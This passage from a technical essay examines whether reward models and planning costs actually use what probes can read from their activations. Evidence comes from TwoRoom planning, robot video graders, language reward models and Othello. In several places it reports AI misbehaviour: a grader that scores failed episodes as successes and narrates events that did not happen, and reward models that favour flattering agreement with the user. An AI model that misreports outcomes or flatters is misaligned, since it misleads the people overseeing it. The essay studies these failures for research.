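The embedding distance barely changes beyond about 80 units from the goal and falls beyond about 120, so a distant agent can appear to make progress by moving away. In 26 of the 37 failures on distant goals, the agent finished further from the goal than it started.

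Yet the position could be decoded from the embeddings. Singh fitted a ridge probe, a linear regression with a penalty on large weights, to the embeddings of 350 positions. On 150 others it reached an R² of 0.992, with an average error of 1.7 units. A high probe score alone is weak evidence, since nonlinear probes for distance scored at least 0.997 even on a frozen random projection in *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (2026). The stronger evidence is that the planner succeeded once it used the probe's output.

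Singh made two repairs, both of which changed only the planner's cost and not the world model. The first decoded positions from the predicted embedding and the goal's embedding, and used the distance between them as the cost. Success on distant goals rose from 26% to 88%. The second needed no position labels. Singh trained a small network to predict how many frames separated two images from the same recording, and used that number as the cost. Success rose to 98%.

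The predicted number of frames correlated less with straight-line distance than the decoded positions did (0.82 against 0.99), but straight-line distance ignores the wall. For pairs of points equally far apart, the small network's prediction was 24% higher on average if the wall stood between them, whereas the squared embedding distance was 4% lower. A designer who searched the model for straight-line distance would have been looking for a less useful quantity than the predicted number of frames.

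The second repair, the small network, was also less robust. On the official LeWorldModel weights, decoded positions raised the success rate from 14% to 70%, but the small network raised it only to 34%. Those weights predict less accurately, so the small network had to score predicted embeddings that differed from real ones. Adding predicted embeddings to its training data only partly helped.

Singh tested one environment, with one training run per model version and 50 episodes per condition. Two other versions, trained with different settings, had embedding distances that rose steadily with true distance. They reached 66% and 80% of the distant goals without any repair, so flat distances are not inevitable.

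### Half a per cent of the distance

*World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the two parts of the squared distance directly, also using LeWorldModel in TwoRoom, with three separately trained copies. A linear probe predicted position with an R² of 0.998. The planner then attempted 40 routes, half of them across the wall, and the straight-line distances were similar in both halves.

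| What the planner minimises | Success |
|---|---|
| Squared distance between whole embeddings | 1.7% |
| Distance between decoded positions | 94.2% |
| Squared distance inside the position subspace | 90.8% |
| Squared distance outside the position subspace | 1.7% |

The position subspace contributed 0.5–0.7% of the full squared distance. It has 2 of the embedding's 192 dimensions, so an even share would have been 1.04%. Position contributed about half to two-thirds of that, so the main problem was the number of other dimensions.

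Increasing the search to 1,000 candidate sequences per round and twice as many rounds still gave only 2.5% success with the full distance. On a separate set of longer routes, Li and colleagues ranked the same candidates by full embedding distance and by decoded position. The first ranking had a rank correlation of 0.02 with the true remaining path length, and the second had 0.86. When they refitted the probe without any of the recordings that supplied the test routes, the position subspace alone still gave 89.2% success.

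Their own repair, the trajectory reachability model, resembles Singh's second one. It learns to predict the time between two states in a recording. On 100 longer routes, it raised success from 7.0% to 96.7%, but success was zero when the time labels were shuffled. The training pairs also had to cover the relevant distances and places. Success on the 40 routes was 97.5% when pairs spanned whole recordings, but 36.7% when no pair was more than 50 steps apart. In one copy of the model, training pairs that included more states near the door raised success on the longer routes from 7% to 60%.

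Simpler corrections failed. Standardising every entry of the embedding gave 3.3% success on the longer routes, and weighting each entry separately, with the weights fitted to true path lengths, gave 21.3%. The embedding probably encodes position along directions that combine many entries, so weighting individual entries cannot isolate it.

The full distance sometimes works better than a learned cost. In PushT, where an arm pushes a T-shaped block, the full distance gave 88% success on nearby goals, and a learned cost gave 78%. Results also differ between world models. Sommer and Schilling trained a critic to estimate the remaining steps and tested it with the same kind of planner on TwoRoom goals 100 steps away. The critic raised success from 13.3% to 73.0% with LeWorldModel, but with PLDM, another world model, success went from 52.0% to 49.3%.

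### The remainder may also depend on position

A third study of LeWorldModel, *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (2026), suggests that the other 99% of the distance does not measure things unrelated to position, like the brightness in the toy example. The study applied Isomap, which measures distance in short hops between neighbouring points, to embeddings from a simple navigation task and recovered a faithful two-dimensional map of the agent's position. If unrelated features dominated the embedding, points close together in it would often come from distant places, and the map would be scrambled.

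The embeddings more likely form a curved sheet. For example, shrinking the straight part of the helix from the first section gives φ(t) = (0.1t, cos t, sin t). A linear probe can still recover t perfectly, but the squared distance from t = 0 is 4.10 at t = π and only 0.39 at t = 2π, so the point twice as far along the curve is much closer in the embedding space. Such curvature would also account for why distances in Singh's data level off and then fall, which Singh leaves unexplained.

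### From planning costs to reward models

Both TwoRoom studies concern world models used for planning, not reward models trained on preferences. LeWorldModel was trained to predict, and its developers chose the distance formula by hand, so no training signal pushed the cost to depend on position. In preference training, by contrast, if position separates the chosen clips from the rejected ones, a reward head that gives position too little weight has a higher loss, so training increases that weight. The 0.5–0.7% figure therefore does not estimate how much position contributes to a preference-trained model's score.

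The comparison supports the narrower claim that a score can be almost independent of a quantity that a linear probe recovers nearly perfectly from the same activation. A new scoring rule can fix this without retraining the network. Rewards like the one in *XIRL* are a closer match because they use the same formula, but their encoder learns to match stages of a task, so their distances may track progress better than LeWorldModel's.

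### Vision-language models that grade robot videos

A vision-language reward model takes a video of a robot and the instruction, and outputs a grade. Unlike the planning costs above, many of these models have been trained to grade. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 vision-language models on 2,831 real-robot episodes with human-checked grades, where 1 means no relevant change and 5 means the final state meets every requirement.

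They also trained two models of their own on about 45,000 graded episodes. Most robot recordings show successes, so they created examples of failure by pairing a video with a different instruction or cutting the video short. Without these examples, the average error of their 4-billion-parameter model rose from 0.85 to 1.45 grade points.

Their 8-billion-parameter model had the lowest average error of the 22, at 0.665 points. GPT-5 mini came second with 0.691, and the worst model had an error of 1.607. The best model's error varied widely between datasets. It was 0.10 on one and 1.39 on another, in which two arms handle a towel. All the outside models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

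Lee and colleagues then used two of the models as rewards to train a real robot arm and tested each resulting policy 20 times per task.

| Source of reward | Average grading error | Toy moved onto towel | Drawer opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | – | 5% | 10% |
| Person | – | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 10% | 45% |

The more accurate grader produced the better policies. In simulation too, grading accuracy had a correlation of 0.83 with the trained policy's success.

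### A toy held above a towel

One mistake that Lee and colleagues describe is purely spatial. The instruction was to pick up a toy monkey and move it on top of a yellow towel. In the final frame, the gripper still held the monkey above the towel, but Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 graded the episode 5 out of 5.

This doesn't show that the model has no representation of the gap between toy and towel. Two models could both grade this way even if only one represents the gap. The first computes only how far the toy and the towel overlap in the image, and has no information about height. The second encodes the gap in a middle layer, where a probe could read it, but its grade depends only on the overlap. Both give a 5 to the hovering toy and to a toy that lies on the towel. They agree on every video, so we couldn't tell them apart from their grades, however many videos we used.

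The camera angle might also hide the gap, so that the information never reaches the model. In RoboReward's own models, the vision network might discard the gap. Lee and colleagues kept that network frozen and trained only the later layers, which couldn't restore the lost information. Or the model may detect the gap and still count a toy held over the towel as "on top" of it. The error would then be in the model's criterion for "on top", not in its representation of the geometry.

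When Lee and colleagues told the model to describe the video in detail, it wrote that the gripper lowered the toy and placed it on the cloth. In another video graded 5, a drawer stayed shut, but the model described a successful pull. Lee and colleagues suggest that the model fills in a typical story from partial evidence. That would fit the finding in *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) that, across 2,197 robot attempts, vision-language models tended to predict success when the evidence was ambiguous. But the descriptions don't show whether the model fills in the story because it never encoded the gap or because its later layers gave the gap too little weight.

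Better behavioural tests can at least show what a grade depends on. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared 27 evaluators on real-robot videos chosen to separate the intended condition from its usual signs. In some videos, for example, the robot moved without any effect or succeeded and then undid its success. The best final grades ranked whole episodes well enough to select good ones, but scores within an episode depended more on how far the episode had advanced than on the state of the task. RoboReward was the worst at detecting setbacks, and no evaluator indicated when the camera view needed to judge the outcome was missing.

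Even a perfectly matched pair of videos, one with the toy on the towel and one with it just above, would show only that the grade doesn't respond to the gap. To find where the difference disappears, researchers have to compare the activations for the two videos layer by layer. The difference could well persist through some of the layers, since a single direction identified contact between gripper and object in the robot policy described in the previous section. If the gap is readable but unused, retraining the later layers or scoring a decoded position might be enough to fix the reward, as it was in TwoRoom, but if the gap is absent, the model needs another camera view or a better vision network.

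## What has been found inside language reward models

Researchers have examined the activations of language reward models more closely than those of video graders. Text has attributes such as harmlessness and correctness instead of distances, but the question is still whether the model lacks the attribute, represents it without using it, or uses it to compute the score. Most published studies show only that a linear probe can read some attribute from the activations. A few also changed something inside the network and measured the effect on the score.

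### Six attributes and a linear classifier

*Probing Preference Representations* introduced MRMBench, a benchmark of what linear probes can read from a reward model. It covers harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The labels come from two existing datasets that grade each response on a four- or five-point scale. The easy version merges the grades into two classes, such as correct and incorrect, while the hard version has three.

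They ran each response through a frozen reward model, took the last layer's activation at the end token, and trained a linear classifier on roughly 10,000 to 15,000 responses per attribute. They tested it on about 1,000 others and repeated the procedure with ordinary language models for comparison. The table shows percentage accuracy on the easy version for the Skywork model that Nadaf also studied and for an instruction-tuned Llama of the same generation and size. The last column is an estimate.

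| Attribute | Skywork reward model | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Always guessing the more common label (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 89.0 | 80.4 | 54.5 |
| Helpfulness | 70.8 | 66.3 | 71.7 |
| Correctness | 72.7 | 69.4 | 74.5 |
| Coherence | 70.1 | 67.0 | 72.6 |
| Complexity | 90.8 | 89.1 | 90.9 |
| Verbosity | 81.9 | 79.1 | 82.2 |
| Average | 79.2 | 75.2 | 74.4 |

The estimate comes from matching scores in the published results. Two small reward models with different backbones, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma and a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA, have identical scores on four attributes and differ by at most 0.2 points on the other two. The simplest explanation is that each probe gave the same answer every time. Many larger models also score exactly 90.9 on complexity and 82.2 on verbosity, where the labels are lopsided. In the training data, 87% of responses count as basic rather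 than expert, and 75% as succinct rather than verbose.

If the estimate is right, only the harmlessness probes clearly beat a constant answer. On the other five attributes, the Skywork probes do slightly worse than one. The activations may still encode those attributes. The training sets are more balanced than the test sets appear to be, so a probe can pick up a real but weak signal and still lose accuracy by predicting the rarer label too often. But these accuracies don't establish that correctness is linearly readable in the Skywork model, and the paper's conclusion that reward models effectively capture human preferences is well supported only for harmlessness.

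### What the backbone already contained

The average gap between the reward model and the ordinary model is only 4 points, but most of the six tasks leave little room for a larger gap. The harmlessness task is more informative. The probe on the ordinary model beats the guessing rate by 25.9 points, and the probe on the reward model beats it by 34.5, so about three quarters of the gain over guessing appears without reward training.

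The paper's main text describes the ordinary models in this comparison as having been through reward training, but the caption to the full results describes them as not trained on preference data. If the main text is right, the gap is weak evidence about inheritance. Developers also commonly train instruction-tuned models on preference data, so a purely pretrained backbone would be a better baseline.

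Other work suggests that reward models start with useful features. *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (2025) used the same instruction-tuned Llama to solve mathematics problems and averaged its activations over each solution. With these averages reduced to 50 dimensions, a linear classifier could tell correct from incorrect solutions with about 80% accuracy at every layer. Some of that accuracy may come from problem difficulty, since a model makes more mistakes on hard problems and a probe could detect hard problems without checking any step of the solution. Comparing correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem would control for difficulty.

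A reward model's score can also reflect preferences inherited from the model it was built on. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), researchers had reward models score every token in the vocabulary as a response, then compared the highest- and lowest-scoring words. Reward models built on Llama and on Gemma differed systematically in the values those words expressed. The researchers traced the differences to the log probabilities of the instruction-tuned models and, before them, the pretrained ones. The differences reappeared when the researchers trained their own reward models on different backbones while controlling the source and quantity of preference data. Because the test measures only scores, it shows that the inherited tendencies affect the output, but not where in the network they are stored.

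The features a reward model inherits from its backbone can both help and mislead a designer searching for an intended quantity. A probe that finds harmlessness in a reward model may be detecting a feature the backbone learned for predicting text, and reward training may never have connected that feature to the score.

### From readable to used

Two further experiments in the MRMBench work bear on whether a reward model's score depends on the probed attributes. In the first, the researchers trained ten reward models and used each to train a policy. *Probing Preference Representations* reports that, for every attribute, probe accuracy on the reward model correlated above 0.8 with how often the resulting policy beat its starting point. However, the reward models differed in backbone (3 or 8 billion parameters) and in the number of training comparisons (50,000 to 400,000). More data could improve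 both the probe's accuracy and the policy even if the score did not depend on the attribute.

The second experiment tried to identify which attributes a particular score relies on. The researchers computed typical activations for each attribute's classes and measured how far a new response's activation was from them. They took a short distance to mean that the score relied heavily on that attribute. But the distance counts every dimension of the activation, including those that don't affect the score.

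The distance was still useful for policy training. When the researchers dropped responses that were far from all the typical activations, the policy's win rate rose from about 57% to 62.5%, whereas dropping the same number at random lowered it to 54%. Distant responses are probably unfamiliar ones, which the reward model is more likely to misjudge. That would explain the improvement whether or not the score uses any of the six attributes.

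The researchers also fitted probes at four depths in a Llama-based reward model and four in a Gemma-based one, and the last layer gave the best results in both. This is compatible with compression at the scored end token, which should preserve attributes that help determine the score. Earlier layers may also do worse because attention has had few chances to bring information about the response to that token.

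### Dividing a score among 64 components

Instead of choosing an attribute and searching for it, Nadaf started from the score and worked backwards. A transformer keeps a running total for each token. Each layer adds two vectors to it: the output of attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and the output of an MLP, a small network that processes each token separately. In a model with 32 layers, the final activation is therefore the token's starting vector e plus 64 additions:

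h = e + (a_1 + m_1) + (a_2 + m_2) + … + (a_32 + m_32).

Here a_i and m_i are what attention and the MLP add in layer i. Taking the inner product with the reward direction w divides the score in the same way:

r = w · e + (w · a_1 + w · m_1) + … + (w · a_32 + w · m_32) + b.

Each term is one component's attribution. For a pair of responses, the difference between a component's two attributions is the amount it contributed to the score gap along w.

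Before the reward head, the model divides h by a number proportional to h's length. Nadaf treats this step as part of w, but the length of h varies between inputs, so no fixed vector can absorb the step. The terms add up exactly to the score only if each input's terms are scaled by that input's own factor.

Stopping the sum early shows how the gap grows with depth. In Skywork, the gap reached half its final size about 90% of the way through the network for all four kinds of pair Nadaf tested (200 pairs each for helpfulness, safety and correctness, and 95 for verbosity). In ArmoRM, the average depth at which the gap reached half its final size ranged from 64% for correctness to 78% for safety, and individual pairs varied much more. Nadaf reports that applying the rescaling at every layer changes these depths little.

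Nadaf attributes ArmoRM's earlier and more variable depths to its 19 objectives. The measure may also contribute, because it uses the plain average of the 19 directions, which may not be the direction that matters for a given pair. If the final gap along that average is small, an ordinary fluctuation in a middle layer can reach half of it.

### Attribution against patching

The last few MLPs have the largest attributions. For every model and kind of pair that Nadaf lists, the last layer's MLP was among the ten largest contributors in at least 192 of 200 pairs. For one helpfulness pair in Skywork, the last three MLPs had attributions of 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91 reward units.

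He then checked these attributions with activation patching. While the model processed the preferred response, he replaced one component's output with that component's output on the rejected response and measured how much the score changed. He repeated this for each of the 64 components, which took about half an hour per pair. On the same helpfulness pair, the largest effects came from the first two layers: 30.31 for the first MLP, 11.53 for the second, and 6.09 for the first layer's attention. The late MLPs had almost no effect. On the correctness pair, attention in three layers between the tenth and the fifteenth had the largest effects.

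The table gives the rank correlation between the size of a component's attribution and the size of its patching effect. The correlation would be 1 if both methods ranked the components identically.

| Pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

Nadaf's explanation is redundancy. If a late component fails, parallel paths can make up for it, but nothing can replace the early layers that everything else depends on.

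A small example shows how this can reverse the ranking. Suppose an early component A detects that a proof is valid and records a 1 in a direction perpendicular to w. If A has recorded a 1, a later component B adds 4 along w. A backup component C comes after B and adds 4 along w only if A has recorded a 1 and B has added nothing. All three output 0 on an invalid proof, so a valid proof scores 4 and an invalid one scores 0.

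| Component | Attribution on the valid proof | Drop in score after swapping in its output on the invalid proof |
|---|---|---|
| A (detector) | 0 | 4 |
| B (main path) | 4 | 0 |
| C (backup) | 0 | 0 |

Attribution ranks B first because B writes the answer along w, while patching ranks A first because both paths depend on A. An auditor who used only attribution would overlook A, which checks the proof, and one who patched only B would conclude that B doesn't matter.

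Rescaling can have a similar effect even when no component acts as a backup. Suppose the model scales every final activation to length 1, w also has length 1, and two components each add 3 along w. Rescaling turns the total of 6 into a score of 1. Removing one component leaves 3, which is also rescaled to 1, so the score stays the same. If instead one component adds 3 along w and the other adds 4 at right angles to it, the activation has length 5 before rescaling and the score is 3/5 = 0.6. The second component has an attribution of zero, but removing it raises the score to 1.

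### How much the negative correlations show

Neither mechanism easily explains the result for the last MLP. No component comes after it to compensate, so only the rescaling could cancel its contribution. In the newer Skywork model that Puri and Prakash measured, the activation for the average sound answer was 78° from w. At that angle, rescaling would cancel only about 4% of a small change along w.

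The way the library aligns two responses may be responsible. It copies activations position by position, up to the length of the shorter response. If the preferred response is longer, its final token isn't copied and keeps its original activation. The last MLP can affect the score only through that token, so its measured effect would be exactly zero however much the MLP contributed. Repeating the test on pairs of equal length would show whether this matters.

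Copying by position could also inflate the early layers' effects. The twentieth token might be "seven" in one response and "because" in the other, so swapping the first MLP's output combines one word's starting vector with the MLP output for another. The largest effect, 30.31, is almost five times the average score gap of 6.4 between helpfulness responses in Skywork. Replacing all the activations at once would change the score only by the gap between the two responses. A much larger change from one component suggests that the patch has produced activations unlike those for any real text. Nadaf acknowledges this danger, and his library includes a check for such activations.

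The correlations also come from a single-author study that used one pair of each kind and two 8-billion-parameter models, both from the same Llama family. They are good reason not to treat attribution as a measure of causal importance, and the toy examples show that it can fail as one in principle, but the correlations don't show how often it fails or in which direction. Even a reliable patching result would show only that the score depends on a certain component. Testing whether that component represents correctness would require pairs that differ in correctness and little else.

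### Six directions named after concepts

Nadaf came closer to testing particular quantities by deriving directions for agreement, verbosity, helpfulness, formality, confidence and hedging from contrasting texts. In Skywork, these directions had cosines with w of 0.245 to 0.340, far above the roughly 0.02 typical of random directions in 4,096 dimensions. When any of them was added to the activations, the score rose almost linearly with the amount added. In ArmoRM, no cosine exceeded 0.08 in absolute value, and adding the directions changed the score about a hundredth as much.

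He interprets the straight lines as strong evidence that the concepts are represented linearly. But close to the output, the linear head produces a straight line for any direction, whether or not it represents a concept. For directions of equal length, the slope would then be proportional to the cosine with w. Skywork's slopes fit this pattern well, at 2.8 to 3.0 times the cosine for all six concepts.

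The directions' names are doubtful as well. Confidence and hedging are roughly opposites, yet both directions raised Skywork's score, by 0.77 and 0.71 per unit added. The agreement direction raised it by 1.00, but when Nadaf gave the model actual responses, it strongly penalised flattering agreement with a false claim. Similarly, the confidence and verbosity directions raised the score, while confident phrasing and extra length in real text lowered it. Those text tests used only two or three pairs each, so chance may explain the conflict. All six directions may also contain some shared property, such as how much the response engages with the question. The effect of these directions on the score therefore isn't evidence that the model bases its score on agreement or confidence.

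The directions for broader qualities overlap too. Nadaf compared the directions for helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity in Skywork and found cosines between 0.53 and 0.92. A reading along the correctness direction would also change with the other three qualities, so it would not be clean in the sense that oversight requires.

### Sparse features that move the score

Researchers using a sparse autoencoder don't have to name the concepts in advance. They train the autoencoder first, then work out what each learned direction, or feature, responds to. *SparseRM* (2025) and *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) propose building new reward models on such features, but researchers can also use the method to examine existing ones.

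In one experiment, two researchers trained sparse autoencoders on six layers of a 7-billion-parameter reward model and obtained about 32,000 features per layer. From a public dataset of about 160,000 human comparisons, they selected the 2,000 pairs with the largest score gaps. They used gradients to estimate each feature's effect on the score, then removed the 300 most promising features one at a time and measured how much the score actually changed.

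Many of the influential features responded to stock phrases. One was active on the word "know" after "I don't", and removing that feature raised one response's score from 4.79 to 6.02. The researchers also edited text to confirm what the features meant. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised its score, and so did conceding that the user was right. Web addresses lowered scores so much that a response containing one scored below an irrelevant fact about Paris.

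The training data explain at least the last of these. When only one response in a pair contained a secure web address, annotators rejected that response 940 times and preferred it 199 times. A rule that always rejected the response with the address would match their choice in 83% of those pairs, without checking whether the address was useful. This is the same kind of shortcut as the rule in Michaud and colleagues' grid.

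Removing a feature changed the score and editing the text moved it as expected, which is direct but incomplete evidence that the reward model uses these features. Removing three features for "you're right" and similar phrases lowered the score of a conceding answer, but not to the level of the plain answer. Removing the five strongest features for parts of web addresses didn't close that gap either. Other features or the autoencoder's errors may account for the rest of the difference. Features for famous names and films seemed to matter, but editing text to match them did not raise scores.

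The choice of pairs also affects what such a search can find. Pairs with extreme gaps favour blunt signals, so a subtle feature for correctness might never appear among the top 300. The researchers did see features that looked desirable, such as staying on topic and using correct grammar. The model was old, and a current reward model may depend less on such phrases.

### Safety features and retraining

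Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, looked for features related to one intended quantity, safety. They trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 safety comparisons, then fitted a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features to activations three quarters of the way through the network. For each feature, they added up its activity over all chosen responses (h⁺) and all rejected ones (h⁻), and computed

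s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C),

where C is the average total activity of a feature and keeps rarely active features from getting extreme scores. A positive s means the feature is more active in the chosen responses.

GPT-4o rated, from 1 to 5, the safety relevance of the features with the largest positive or negative s. On a random sample of 500 features, its ratings matched people's in over 80% of cases and never differed by more than 2 points. The 100 most contrasting features mostly received ratings near 5, while randomly chosen ones were spread across the scale. Shi and colleagues kept 32 features with the top rating.

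The highest-ranked feature shows why labels should be interpreted carefully. GPT-4o described it as content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material. Its s of 0.59 means it was nearly four times as active, or more, in the chosen responses, which should be the safer ones. The feature may respond to harm as a subject, which refusals often mention, rather than to harmful advice. An auditor who relied only on the description would expect the score to fall when the feature is active.

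To test the features, Shi and colleagues used them to rank the training pairs. They reversed the labels of the pairs whose chosen response looked safest by these features, and trained new reward models on the altered data. Safety scores dropped substantially, while scores on ordinary chat hardly changed. When they instead removed the lowest-ranked pairs, safety scores improved.

The features must therefore contain readable information about which comparisons teach safety. This does not show that the original reward models use the features, because the intervention changed the data and produced different networks. A feature can differ between chosen and rejected responses simply because the texts differ. One could test whether the original models use the 32 features by suppressing them and checking whether the models still prefer safe responses.

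### Comparing estimated with true feedback

All these studies face the difficulty that nobody knows exactly what rule produced the human labels. Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023) avoided this by choosing the rule themselves in *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*. They studied policies instead of reward models and asked how accurately a policy's activations reflect the feedback it was trained on.

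Researchers trained three language models with 70 to 160 million parameters to continue film reviews in a positive tone. The reward came from a lexicon in which human annotators had rated words from −4 to +4. It was the sum of the words' ratings divided by 5, limited to between −10 and +10. The researchers could then compare the feedback estimated from the activations with each word's true rating.

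For the estimate, they made sets of three sentences that differed in a single word, such as "great", "okay" and "awful". They measured how far the activations for the positive and negative words were from those for the neutral word, and gave the negative word's distance a minus sign. They then trained a linear probe to predict this signed distance from activations transformed by sparse autoencoders.

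The rank correlations between the estimates and the true ratings were only 0.02, 0.04 and 0.09, compared with −0.04 for a probe with random weights. For example, one model's probe gave "precious" a value of −0.81, although its true rating is 2.7. Yet the probes got the sign right for 76–82% of positive words and 84–92% of negative ones. This is hard to reconcile with the low correlations, because with equal numbers of positive and negative words, signs that accurate would give a rank correlation of about 0.3 even if the order within each group were random. Most of the test words may have had the same sign.

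A low correlation could mean that the policies never learned the finer ratings, or that the method missed them. The method could miss them because distance from the neutral word includes every difference between the two words, and sentiment may be a small part of it, as position was in TwoRoom. The errors were smaller for words that the policy wrote more often, which favours the first explanation, because a policy gets little feedback on words it rarely writes.

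In a coarser test, Marks and colleagues used direct preference optimization to train four models to be either helpful and harmless, or toxic. Probes distinguished favoured from disfavoured text with at least 99.8% accuracy. Linear probes can thus detect a broad difference between good and bad text, but a pretrained model may well separate such texts before any feedback. Fitting the same probes to the models before preference training would show how much the feedback added.

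To test whether the policies use the features, the researchers also had GPT-4 pick out those that seemed relevant to writing positive reviews, then set them to zero. The average reward fell from 2.07 to 1.96 in the smallest model and from 1.95 to 1.69 in the largest, but stayed at 1.43 in the third. Two of the policies therefore appear to use these features a little. The small drops could mean that the models store sentiment in several places, or that GPT-4 chose the wrong features.

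## What a failed probe does and does not show

Suppose a researcher fits linear probes for the distance to the goal throughout a reward model, and none of them works. It is tempting to conclude that the model does not track distance, meaning that it does not compute the distance and base its score on it. But the conclusion follows only if all of these premises are true:

1. A model that tracks distance computes it in all the situations tested, not just in some.
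2. The researcher searched the layers and tokens that hold it.
3. The model encodes distance itself, not a related quantity that does the same job.
4. The encoding is linear.
5. The data were plentiful and varied enough for a linear probe to find it.

Earlier sections described how most of these can be false. Similar reasoning still appears in published methods. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) states that a model cannot use information that a probe reads no better than chance. This is nearly right for a layer that feeds straight into a linear output, because the output must then be uncorrelated with the quantity. It is wrong for earlier layers. On the square, a linear probe for distance has an R² of 0 on a layer that holds x and y, but the next few layers can compute the distance from them exactly.

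### Black and white, mine and yours

The best-known example of searching for the wrong variable is the Othello network from the first section. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained this eight-layer transformer on 20 million random legal games, each written as a list of the squares played. The network's top choice for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Whether a move is legal depends on where both players' discs are, so the researchers fitted probes that classified each square as black, white or empty.

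Linear probes misclassified at least 20% of squares, not much better than the 27% error on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer misclassified only 1.7%, compared with about 26% on the untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that if the network represented the board, it did not do so in a simple linear form.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) probed the same network for whether each disc belonged to the player about to move, and the best linear probe accuracy rose from 75% to 99.6%. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found almost identical accuracies for the new labels at every layer.

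A disc's colour is hard for a linear probe to read because it is the product of two variables. Let m be +1 for my disc and −1 for yours, and let t be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The colour is then m·t, with +1 for black. If m and t are independent and each is +1 half the time, m·t is uncorrelated with both, so a linear probe gets an R² of 0 for colour even from a layer that holds m and t exactly. The 75% accuracy comes mostly from empty squares. Averaged over a game, about 47% of squares are empty, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed every disc's colour would be right about 73% of the time.

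The problem disappears if the researcher uses only positions where black is to move. Ownership and colour then coincide, and a linear probe for colour works. On positions where white is to move, the same probe would get nearly every colour backwards. Baldwin's *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations* reports that Nanda's first linear probes were similarly restricted to alternate moves. For a reward model, one can fit a separate probe for each goal, instruction or camera angle and compare the probes' directions. If each probe works but the directions differ, the model probably stores a related quantity that has to be combined with the context.

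Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. In their example, a network that computes gravity might well store the squared distance between two objects, because the force depends on it. Someone looking for distance in a reward model should therefore also try its square, its logarithm, the steps remaining, the progress per step and the gripper's position relative to the goal. Each additional target increases the chance of a lucky fit, so the final choice needs testing on fresh data.

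They then tested whether the network uses the ownership directions. They changed a disc's owner by adding the probe's direction to the activations, and compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Li and colleagues had reached 0.12 using their nonlinear probe to guide the edits. They had thus found a board representation that the network used, and were mistaken only about its form.

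### A search in the wrong place

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found that a network's output was affected by information in activations from which linear probes read it poorly. They trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count objects in images. The network computes an activation for each image patch and takes its answer from an extra summary token. They copied the activation of object A from an image containing A and B into an image containing only A. In the middle layers, this changed the answer from 1 to 2, although the copied patch showed the same object in both images. In the last layers, linear probes read the count from object patches with over 90% accuracy, but copying the activations of those patches no longer affected the answer.

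The middle-layer patches probably carry only part of the count. When Huang and Chang copied one object's activation from a three-object image into a one-object image, the network's answer rose to 2 but never to 3. Their results come from one trained network and 20 pairs of synthetic images, so they show that such a mismatch can happen but not how common it is.

The best layer is hard to guess in advance. *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues, 2023) describes transformers trained on mazes written as text. In the strongest model, linear probes could reconstruct the maze's walls from a single token, the marker that opens the path, and worked best at the second layer. In Baldwin's Othello network, probes were most accurate at layer 6, but replacing the whole board representation worked most cleanly at layers 4 and 5.

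Patching whole activations requires no assumption about how the model encodes distance. A researcher could take two clips that differ only in how far the gripper is from the cup, and copy the activations from one to the other, one layer and token at a time. If a copied activation moves the score towards that of the clip it came from, it carries something that depends on the distance. That may not be the distance itself but something that changed with it, such as how much of the cup the gripper hides. Attribution along the reward direction can't replace patching here, because the two methods gave different results about which components matter in the reward models that Nadaf examined.

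### Too little data, or too narrow a range

A probe can miss a linear code simply because it has too many weights for its data. Suppose distance is linearly readable from 4,096-dimensional activations with an R² of 0.8. If the activations are normally distributed, ordinary least squares with n examples multiplies the unexplained variance on new data by about

1 + 4,096 / (n − 4,097).

With 5,000 examples this factor is 5.5, and the expected R² on new clips is about −0.11. With 50,000 examples the factor is 1.09, and the expected R² is 0.78. A penalty on large weights reduces the problem, but the penalty has to be tuned.

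A probe can also have a low R² because the distances in the data vary too little. A probe with a typical error of 2 cm has an R² of 0.96 on clips whose distances have a standard deviation of 10 cm, but an R² of 0 if the standard deviation is 2 cm. Reporting the error in centimetres as well as R² makes this easy to spot.

### What a flexible probe can learn by itself

A nonlinear probe may succeed where a linear one fails, as it did for Othello, but a sufficiently flexible probe can also learn the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with ELMo, an early language model. The real task was to label each word with one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed random label from the same 45, so a probe could succeed only by recognising the word and memorising its label.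 They call the difference between a probe's accuracy on the two tasks its selectivity.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

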